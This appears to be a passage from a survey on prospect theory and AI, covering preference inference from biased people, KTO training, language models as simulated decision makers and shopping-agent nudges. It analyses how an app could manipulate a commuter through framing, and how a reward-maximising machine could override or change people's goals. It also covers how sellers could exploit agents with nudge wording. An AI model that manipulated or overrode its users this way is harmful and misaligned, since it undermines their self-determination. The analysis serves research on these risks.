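Horter and colleagues tested this on questions about 29 biases, with simulated human answers that favoured the biased option three times out of four. The language model chose the correct option 42.4% of the time before training. Ordinary training cut this to 1.8%, because the model learned the majority's error. With the adjusted β, accuracy rose to 67.6%.

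The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four where it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point. The judge's idea of a biased answer thus serves as the extra assumption that the impossibility theorem requires. That is reasonable for errors of logic, which have a correct answer, but there is no correct answer to whether someone should accept an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100.

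Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, considered whether a system could instead detect a bias by acting on the user. They first proved that watching a user's choices may not be enough to reveal the bias. Suppose a product works half the time, but the user notices only 80% of its successes. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user of a product that works 40% of the time. A system that sees the choices but not the results can't tell the two users apart, however long it watches.

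Confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict what they already believe, is easier to expose. If the system makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user will give it up, while a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. This test can be useless for a fixed bias like the one in the product example, and it requires the system to work against the person it is meant to help.

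### Serving a bias or correcting it

Even if the app has correctly identified the commuter's loss aversion, the right recommendation depends on whether that aversion is a mistake. If it is, recommending the main road wastes two minutes a day on average. If a lost minute really does hurt 2.25 times as much as a gained minute helps, recommending the shortcut makes the commuter worse off by the equivalent of 1.75 minutes. The app should therefore recommend the shortcut only if the probability that the aversion is a mistake is at least 47%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no amount of observing the commuter is enough to determine that probability.

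Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting what people say they want risks paternalism. They defend their method by arguing that it applies only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence is weaker for loss aversion than for logical errors, because researchers still dispute how far loss aversion reflects confusion, effort or real feelings about losses.

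The machine could also tell the commuter that the shortcut is two minutes faster on average and leave the choice to them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to AI that pushes a position or tries to influence users, and many wanted it to leave decisions to the human. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) goes further by having a language model prompt people to reflect on their values before the system learns from them. It cites consumer research in which reflecting on trade-offs made preferences more stable. Prompting reflection seems the best default when there is time for it, but it is not neutral. The people in Slovic and Tversky's study who changed their minds had heard an argument for one answer, and a machine that chooses the arguments can influence what people conclude.

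An accurate model of biases also makes manipulation easier. Suppose shops along the shortcut pay the app for each customer it sends past. If the app describes the shortcut as ten minutes faster or six minutes slower than the main road, the loss-averse commuter takes it 29% of the time. The app could instead say that the main road saves six minutes compared with the slowest journey, while the shortcut saves either 16 minutes or nothing. If the commuter adopts that reference point, nothing looks like a loss, and they take the shortcut 73% of the time. Both descriptions are true and contain the same information, so an app that modelled the commuter as noisily rational would predict the same choices under either one.

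*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) warns that AI systems can detect and exploit such biases on a large scale, but adds that an accurate and unbiased system can correct human errors. Exploiting biases and correcting errors are hard to tell apart by their effects. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. The paid-for wording passes this test if only average time matters to the commuter, because it leads to shorter journeys, but fails if lost minutes hurt more. Applying the test therefore requires knowing the reward, which the machine is unsure of. The test also counts a failure to make someone perfectly rational as overriding them, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that it does not capture mental integrity or self-determination.

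They also show why a machine that maximises an inferred reward may have an incentive to override people. If it is confident that it knows what an irrational person wants, it can achieve more of that by taking over the person's decisions. Uncertainty does not remove this incentive. Suppose the machine can score 0.5 on the person's present goal. It can also change the person so that they pursue an easier goal, on which it can score 1, while its score on the original goal falls only to 0.497. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to the new goal being what the changed person truly wants, the change has an expected score of 0.502, so the machine will make it.

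## Training language models with a prospect-theoretic loss

Developers who train a language model on human ratings also need a model of the raters. The usual method for learning from comparisons treats raters as noisily rational. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead models them with a value function adapted from prospect theory. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), is the most direct use of the theory in training language models.

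### From pairs of answers to single ratings

A language model gives every possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x), and preference training adjusts these probabilities to suit human judgements. It usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, the reference model, and penalise the trained model for drifting too far from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. It takes two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred, and minimises

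−log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where r(y) = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), the logistic function. The log ratio r is the implied reward, because under the softmax rule it equals an option's utility, apart from a scale factor and a constant. (Here a high β keeps the model close to its default, the reverse of its effect in that rule.)

Most users never compare two answers. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one, and KTO can learn from that:

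1. Take a prompt and a single answer that someone marked desirable or undesirable, and calculate its implied reward r.
2. Subtract a reference point z₀, the KL divergence of the current model from the reference model. This is the average implied reward of the answers the current model would give.
3. Calculate the value v, which is λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one. The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default.
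4. Subtract v from the answer's weight to get the loss, and adjust the model to reduce it.

Suppose a good answer and a bad answer are each 100 tokens (word fragments) long, β is 0.1, and z₀ is 2. Also suppose training has made each token of the good answer 10% more likely and each token of the bad answer 5% less likely.

| Answer | Implied reward r | Distance from z₀ | Value v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
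| Good | 100 × log 1.10 = 9.5 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Bad | 100 × log 0.95 = −5.1 | 7.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Both losses were 0.5 before training, when the two models were identical. If training had made the good answer more likely through a change that also altered the model's other answers, z₀ would have risen too and cancelled some of the improvement.

Calculating z₀ exactly would mean generating many new answers, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt with an answer to a different prompt, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They admit this estimate is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would be too.

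### What remains of the 1992 theory

KTO keeps the reference point and S-shape of prospect theory's value function, but it replaces the power function with a logistic function because the power function made training numerically unstable. KTO omits probability weighting because people do not see the probabilities of all the answers a model could give.

Loss aversion is optional in KTO. With both weights at 1, raising a good answer's implied reward adds as much value as lowering a bad answer's by the same amount. Even unequal weights differ from Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion, because they depend on the answer's label, not on which side of the reference point it falls. A good answer with an implied reward below z₀ is a loss in their sense, but KTO still gives it the weight for good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that the two would coincide once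 training had put every good answer above z₀ and every bad one below.

The theory describes the person judging the answers, and the trained model does not acquire that person's attitude to risk as a result. If users gave a thumbs-down to cautious investment advice, a high λ_U would train the model to give bolder advice. Researchers have to test language models separately to find out how they choose between gambles.

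### Results across model sizes

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, they split each preference pair into a desirable and an undesirable answer. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against those in the dataset. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, where DPO tended to produce long, rambling answers. The two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models.

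Human judges also favoured KTO. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred the answers of a KTO-trained Mistral model to those in the dataset 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for the DPO-trained model.

KTO also worked on very unbalanced data. When the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers for a Llama model, leaving one for every ten undesirable answers, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. They set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1, which as psychology would describe someone who feels gains 13 times as strongly as losses. The setting makes sense as a correction for scarce data, because it gives the desirable answers together a third more weight than the undesirable ones.

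### Whether loss aversion does any work

Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed one part of KTO at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point (z₀ = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Value function concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
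| Straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Bad answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Counting bad answers double, which is close to average human loss aversion, lowered both scores. It helped slightly on a programming test, so equal weights are not always best, but these results give no evidence that human loss aversion makes a good training rule. The S-shape seems to matter much more than the weighting. The concave version, which uses the same logarithmic curve as DPO, scored about the same as DPO.

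Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to image generators and tried three value functions. The S-shaped function did better than the fully concave and fully convex ones.

Explanations of KTO often give loss aversion a larger role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the stronger effect of a thumbs-down as the method's central insight, but gives good and bad answers the same default weight of 1. Hugging Face's software documentation, *KTO Trainer*, also links the weights to loss aversion, but recommends using them to correct imbalances, so that the total weight on good answers is equal to that on bad ones or up to a third higher. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding the worst answers matters more than producing the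 best.

"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also claims that older methods work partly because they already reflect human biases. It calls a loss human-aware if, roughly, the loss subtracts a reference point from the implied reward and passes the result through a function that never decreases. DPO, which uses the rejected answer as its reference point, meets this definition, as does PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the paper's tests, DPO and a simplified PPO did at least as well as two methods that do not meet it, and significantly better on models with at least 13 billion parameters. But the four methods differ in many other ways, so human-awareness may not explain the results. The definition also requires neither loss aversion nor an S-shaped function, so a human-aware loss need not closely resemble human psychology.

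### Noisy and contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer an explanation for KTO's success that doesn't rely on psychology. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so KTO learns little from answers far from the reference point. Suppose a user clicks thumbs-up on gibberish by mistake, and the model gives it such a low probability that β(r − z₀) is −5. KTO then gives the update towards the gibberish about a fortieth of the maximum weight. DPO gives the most weight to pairs the model gets most wrong, so an equally mistaken pair would get over 99% of the maximum.

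KTO does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones that are hard to learn, so it may underfit, meaning it fails to learn real patterns in the data. As a remedy, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. They expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and contain little noise.

KTO also differs from DPO when people disagree about which answer is better. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reference model gives B ten times as often as A, and β is 0.1. The best policy under DPO still gives B 57% of the time. Under KTO, with equal weights and a fixed reference point, every update favours A, however likely A has already become. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as protection against a bad outcome, since DPO can leave the minority's choice as the most likely answer. But DPO's result is a compromise between the votes and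 the reference model, while nothing in KTO's loss stops the updates before they override the other 45%. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and could make people's preferences more alike if developers used such models widely.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that a method can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback without prospect theory. It trains the model as an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the implied reward, and proves that reducing the classifier's loss also reduces an upper bound on DPO's loss. The method matched DPO and KTO on paired data and did better on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its loss has the concave shape that did badly in the KTO experiments. However, *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that this loss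 uses a different reference point, the average implied reward of good and bad answers. The S-shape may therefore matter less than the KTO experiments suggest.

### Bringing probability distortion back

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) use a part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out, its account of how people perceive probabilities. They use it to explain why online training, in which the model keeps producing new answers for judgement, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set. They assume that people exaggerate the chance of a model's best and worst answers, as they do with sums of money. To maximise the value people perceive, training should then use answers in proportion to their perceived probabilities. New answers from the current model match these proportions more closely than old answers from another model.

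They also prove that clipping, which PPO and its successor GRPO use to limit how far one update can change a token's probability, is a limiting case of a sampling method derived from the 1992 weighting function. The link to human perception is loose, because the human curve corresponds to a γ between 0 and 1, while they obtain clipping by letting the equivalent parameter grow without limit.

In practice, Liu and colleagues make two changes to an existing loss. Every few steps, they replace the reference model with the trained model from one step earlier. They also clip each token's probability ratio before calculating the loss, to between 0.22 and 4.48 in their experiments. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat a stronger model at following instructions, after a correction for the length of the answers:

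| Loss | Offline | Offline with both changes | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

The changes therefore closed almost the whole gap, and offline GRPO ran over six times as fast with them as online GRPO did. KTO's result depends on the length correction. Without it, the win rate rose only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online training. The old answers also had to be good enough. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the modified DPO matched online training with answers from one source but fell ten points short with answers from another.

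These results support the recipe more than the theory behind it. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but clipping was also necessary to close the gap. The recipe also let GRPO collect new answers 64 times less often on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, even though human perception has no obvious bearing on whether a solution is correct. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive the probabilities of text, and they acknowledge that the pattern found with money may not apply to it.

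### KTO against the methods of 2026

A more controlled comparison found little advantage for KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models from one family with the same data and software, changing only the algorithm. In 100 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of 19 alternatives to DPO, including KTO, significantly outperformed it. In the main comparison at that size, KTO solved 51% of the GSM8K problems, DPO 49% and a version of GRPO 58%. At 7 billion parameters, KTO solved 80% and DPO 84%.

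KTO therefore did not repeat its earlier 13.5-point lead on the same benchmark. Li's pairs came from the model's own attempts at mathematics problems, which have definite answers, so probably few of the labels were wrong or contradictory. If so, KTO would lose its advantage, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues' own analysis. On harder mathematics and on general reasoning, the methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters differed by less than one percentage point.

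Offline methods also give a model no chance to try new solutions during training. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, note that complex reasoning often requires such exploration, and therefore online methods. KTO remains useful mainly because it does not need paired answers, which is why *ToolRec* (2026) uses it to train a model that suggests queries to users of on-device assistants. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) extends KTO to speech, estimating how much each token contributes to a listener's judgement instead of rating the whole output.

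## Language models as stand-ins for human decision makers

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may pick up their attitudes to risk without anyone programming them in. If it does, researchers who need a simulated customer could ask a model to choose instead of writing down a value function and picking a loss-aversion coefficient. This works only if language models depart from expected utility in the same ways people do.

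In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave a set of classic psychology experiments to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Dubedy (2026) reports in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 reproduced several human biases, including framing effects and signs of loss aversion. But GPT-3 may have been repeating published answers, because its training text probably described many of these experiments. Later researchers wrote new problems to avoid this, and their results conflict.

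### Framing effects in stories

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, put seven new scenarios to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each scenario offered a sure half-point, an even chance of one point or a 25% chance of two points, so the expected value was always the same. One version described an opportunity and the other a threat. Prospect theory predicts that the sure option will be less popular under threat. The table shows how often the models chose it:

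| Scenario | Opportunity | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Payne concludes that prospect theory emerges in language models, but that the effect depends on the subject of the story. The championship result is weaker evidence of prospect theory than it looks, because a coach who cares only about winning has good reason to play safe in the opportunity version and gamble in the threat version, even without weighing losses differently from gains. In the opportunity version the game is tied, so a sure half-point lead is enough to win the title. In the threat version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, and would still lose if it conceded half a point less.

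The border and maritime scenarios are better evidence, though the models mostly moved to the middle option. Across the three geopolitical scenarios in English, they chose the riskiest option once in more than 700 decisions. In the career scenario, all five models showed the reverse of the predicted effect. The threat version of that scenario mentions widespread layoffs, and the sure option is a guaranteed job in a stable field, which most advisers would recommend. The models may simply be following the conventional advice for each situation.

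Payne also gave two of the models the choice in mathematical symbols, and the framing effect vanished. The models judged the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. But the answers that Payne reproduces all start from a linear value function, which the problem seems to have supplied. The three options are equal by definition under such a function, so this test shows that the models could do the calculation but gives little evidence about whether they have a bias. When Payne made them pick one option, they always took the sure one.

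### Fitting prospect theory to a model

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, which they later softened and retitled *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. They had seven models choose one lottery from each of 35 pairs, which economists had first used in Vietnam, and repeated each choice 256 times. They then fitted prospect-theory parameters to each model's choices.

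No parameters fitted two of the seven models well enough to meet the study's criteria. The other five passed, but often with parameters that no ordinary person would have. The people in Vietnam had a loss aversion of 2.63. Among the models that passed, Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest with 1.50, while a small Qwen model scored 0.01, so it almost ignored losses. The Qwen model and GPT-5-Mini underweighted small probabilities, whereas people usually overweight them when they read the odds.

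Wang and colleagues then replaced the percentages with phrases such as "very likely", after estimating from each model's choices the probability it assigned to each phrase. This kept the odds roughly the same, but the estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting changed considerably. The experiment did not test people, who might be just as inconsistent.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Payne asked whether a threatening story makes a model take more risks. Wang and colleagues asked whether one set of curves can explain a model's choices across a long series of lotteries presented without a story. A model can take more risks in a threatening story even if no single set of curves fits its lottery choices, for example if it has learned that desperate teams gamble but has no stable attitude to losing money. The instructions also differed. Wang and colleagues switched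 off step-by-step reasoning in the open models and told the two commercial ones not to calculate expected values, to get quick, intuitive answers. Without such restrictions, many models do calculate. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, also used cumulative prospect theory and found that most of the models they studied were risk-neutral.

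### Reasoning and conversational models

The type of model matters too. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (February 2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models with 360 people who faced the same choices. They started from three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the chooser had to explain the decision. Some versions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs.

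The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, chose much like a risk-neutral maximiser. For the leading commercial reasoning models, the correlations between their choices and the maximiser's ranged from 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5. Training in mathematics seems to explain the difference, because a Qwen model with that training belonged to the first group and its conversational counterpart to the second.

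Neither conversational models nor reasoning models closely resembled people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Conversational models were somewhat more human-like than reasoning models, but changing the order of the options or turning gains into losses affected their choices much more than it affected people's. A researcher who used a conversational model as a simulated person could find a large framing effect where real people would show a small one.

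Lists of past payoffs made the leading models, especially the conversational ones, choose more like humans and less like the maximiser. The human participants, by contrast, chose more like the maximiser when they saw a list.

Ge and colleagues tested only three pairs of gambles, which they chose to bring out human departures from expected value. Their fitted parameters also depend heavily on the version of prospect theory used. One version gave the human participants an exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.79, close to the values for most language models. Another fitted the same human choices about equally well with an exponent of 0.04 and a γ of 0.13. Similar parameters are therefore weak evidence that a language model and a person choose alike.

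### The trend towards risk neutrality

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tracked how attitudes to risk have changed from one generation of models to the next. In their basic problem, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens (here, points in a game) and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each choice 50 times. The amount at which the model switches from the gamble to the sure tokens gives its certainty equivalent.

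They gave this problem to 15 OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-sized models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10, but 9.49 amounts to risk neutrality because the sure amounts were whole numbers. A model that gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure option when offered 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5. The smaller models' certainty equivalents varied more erratically across generations, but by GPT-5.6 all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

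A person with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, estimated from students, would value this gamble at 7.5 tokens. GPT-4.1's valuation was very close to that on this one problem, but its successors' valuations are further from it.

The newer models were also more consistent. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the problem in 37 ways and, in 31 other versions, added a sentence that should make no difference, such as a warning that a financial adviser would review the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their choices. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the two trends have one cause, because a model that calculates the expected value and acts on it will give the same answer whatever the wording.

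To test this explanation, they compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on game choices and on 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop variety or investing a pension fund. The context changed the choices of GPT-4o in 10 of 21 cases and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13, but it affected their successors only in the pension case. Two AI judges then read the models' explanations. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value correctly but then decided against it because of details in the story. Newer models mentioned the story less. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% to 93% in the GPT family. These explanations agree with the choices, though a model's explanation may not reveal how it decided.

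The trend has exceptions. GLM-5.2 was more cautious than its predecessor on plain gambles, and Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 scenarios. In one of these, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10 that way. Opus 5 chose the sure 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and argued that oversight catches errors it might miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared averages and gambled even when the sure option was 34. Opus 5 departs from expected value here because it objects to the goal of making more decisions without review, which is different from the distortions that prospect theory describes.

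Mikaelson and colleagues' figures show that Opus 5 was less stable than the other three models, although they write that it was "substantially more stable." They measure stability by the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, which was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and no more than 0.04 for any of the others. Showing Opus 5 all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time shifted its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, while the other models' certainty equivalents did not change. Mikaelson and colleagues left its successor, Opus 5.5, out of the main analysis because it refused to answer so often. It refused the choice about AI autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

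Models also become less risk-neutral when large sums of money are at stake. Four leading models grew steadily more cautious as the expected value of the gambles rose from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5 valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million the same as a certain payment of about $7.6 million. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts about $9 million for a person. The models may have learned this caution from human text, since people also tend to become more cautious as real stakes rise, or their later training may have made them careful about serious consequences.

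All these gambles have even odds, so the study can't measure probability weighting. A certainty equivalent of 7.57 could mean that GPT-4.1 gave the 50% chance a weight of 0.42, as the students did, or that it gave the chance its full weight but valued each extra token less than the one before. GPT-4.1 would probably overvalue a 5% chance of a prize under the first explanation, and would undervalue it under the second. The study therefore doesn't show how the models treat small chances of disaster, which matter most for safety.

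In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between sure amounts and even-odds gambles, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people.

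Marks and Vollberg also asked the same models how outcomes would feel, and the results were different. Eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses when each outcome was presented separately. Two models also rated the outcomes side by side. Their ratings then became almost proportional to the amounts, and the bias towards gains disappeared or reversed. A researcher who used such ratings to predict people's choices could therefore get even the direction of loss aversion wrong.

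### Asking a model to play a person

A researcher can try to restore human-like choices by telling the model whom to represent. Mikaelson and colleagues did a simple version of this when they asked models to choose for themselves, for a human or for another AI. The table shows some of the certainty equivalents for the 20-token gamble:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
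| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first three models evidently predict that people are risk-averse, and their answers on this gamble are close to the 7.5 tokens for a person with the 1992 parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models made no distinction. A short instruction therefore helps with some models but not others.

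Dubedy gave GPT-4.1 more detailed roles in a slot-machine game. The model played a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50, and could stop at any time within 50 rounds. The rich character played 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. Dubedy takes this as a sign of prospect theory, arguing that the poor character starts in the domain of losses.

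A simpler explanation is that the model followed the instructions in its prompts, which were to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" for the rich character and to "take calculated risks to improve your financial situation" for the poor one. Under prospect theory, having $50 feels like a loss only if the person compares it with a larger sum. If the reference point is the starting balance, all three characters should refuse a fair even-odds bet, given the usual loss aversion. To separate the effect of poverty from that of the instructions, Dubedy would have had to give all three characters the same goal.

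The poor character also learned little. Its rating of the game's risk barely changed over the rounds, and the model's fairness ratings differed by only six points out of 100 between a machine that paid out 50% of the time and one that paid out 35% of the time. *What Do LLMs Want?*, by Cook, Modig and colleagues, likewise found that instructions steer models' preferences less effectively in complex, changing settings than in simple ones. Many of the settings that researchers would like to simulate, such as markets, are complex and changing.

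### Training on human choices

Another approach is to train a model on people's actual choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), using data from 160 psychology experiments. Their model, also called Centaur, can take part in any experiment that can be described in words. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) reports that data from such models are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but recommends continually checking the models against human data they were not trained on.

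*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) explains why such checks matter. In tests on three tasks, Centaur predicted people's choices well, but the behaviour it generated on its own differed systematically from theirs. Predicting is easier because the model sees what the person actually did up to that point. If someone repeats their previous choice 90% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time, but it will never switch when it has to generate a whole series of choices itself. Centaur's errors are presumably subtler, but in a simulation the model has to build on its own earlier choices, and high predictive accuracy does not show that it can do this realistically.

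Other critics dispute that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mental mechanism, and could learn regularities in data that have nothing to do with minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system reaches them as people do. Someone who only needs simulated customers to behave realistically can accept both points as long as the task resembles the training experiments. Both points become a practical problem when the task is new, because without a known mechanism it is hard to predict when Centaur will stop behaving like people.

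### Shopping agents and nudges

A model that chooses on someone's behalf can have biases that matter whether or not they are human. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, let 17 models shop on a realistic website. The agent compared two similar products and put one in the cart. In some trials, the researchers added a nudge to one product's page, such as a line calling it a best seller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. Thirty people made the same choices. The table shows by how many percentage points each feature raised the chance of a purchase:

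| Chooser | Higher rating | Nudge | Nudge, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 10 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 8 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 31 | 56 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. That is true of the average across all features, but in the ordinary trials nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did. The very large effects appeared when the researchers made ratings and prices equal, which they did not do in the tests with people. If two products are otherwise identical, choosing the one an expert recommends is not obviously a mistake. The human figures are also uncertain, because there were only 30 participants and only the effect of nudges was statistically significant.

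The models' sensitivity to product order is harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose the product it saw first, and when ratings and prices were equal, most of the other models favoured the second. Agents also responded more to whether ratings differed than to how much they differed, so a seller could gain a lot from a tiny advantage.

A seller can easily exploit this susceptibility to nudges. The Wirecutter line had the largest effect of the ten nudges, though the agents had no independent evidence that it was true. As with money pumps, a seller with access to the same model can test the wording in private and then use it on every copy. The susceptibility does not depend on the preferences prospect theory describes, or even on an attitude to risk. A nudge could also sway o3, a reasoning model of the kind that tends to maximise expected value in lotteries.

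Users can get some protection by stating their preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, those nudges had almost no effect. But when they said that the user highly valued such recommendations, agents followed the nudge in nearly every choice, regardless of price and rating. A preference stated in a sentence thus turned the nudge's effect almost fully on or off, instead of being weighed against other factors. This is also a problem for simulations, because a character described as thrifty may always buy the cheapest product, which few thrifty people do.

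### Poorer simulations and more predictable agents

A newer model simulates people less accurately than GPT-4.1 did, at least for simple gambles and without special instructions. In the earlier insurance example, people would pay up to $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, which leaves an insurer up to $3 above the expected loss to cover its costs. Risk-neutral customers would pay no more than $5, so a simulated insurance market would fail even though the real one might do well. A market of identical models would also lack the variety of a human population. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents in a group were more alike than people in a group. Most of the newest models also switch abruptly from the gamble to the sure option at a single price, whereas people switch gradually.

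The best model for a simulation depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models on more than 10,000 human decisions. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version trained further to be a helpful assistant. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model was the better predictor of people's decisions almost ten times as often as the assistant. The assistants did better on lotteries and one-round games. People often choose the better option in an ordinary lottery, so a model that leans towards rational answers can predict them well on average and still miss the cases where they depart from expected utility. In repeated games people retaliate and return favours, and a base model seems to capture this better.

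The same changes make newer models easier to rely on as agents. If a model consistently picks the option with the higher expected value, its owner can predict what it will do in untested tasks. Money pumps that exploit probability weighting also won't work on it. But the owner may not want a risk-neutral agent to manage a pension fund, and a developer who prefers caution may have to train for it.

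Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model will act when it has real tasks and tools. Even in their lotteries, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million. An investor who tests an agent on a small account could therefore find it more cautious with a large one.

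## Satisficing as a safeguard against over-optimisation

A model that always picks the option with the highest expected value serves its owner well only if the owner has measured value correctly. The owner usually has to rely on a stand-in, such as points in a game or user ratings. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a warning about such measures. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, states the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

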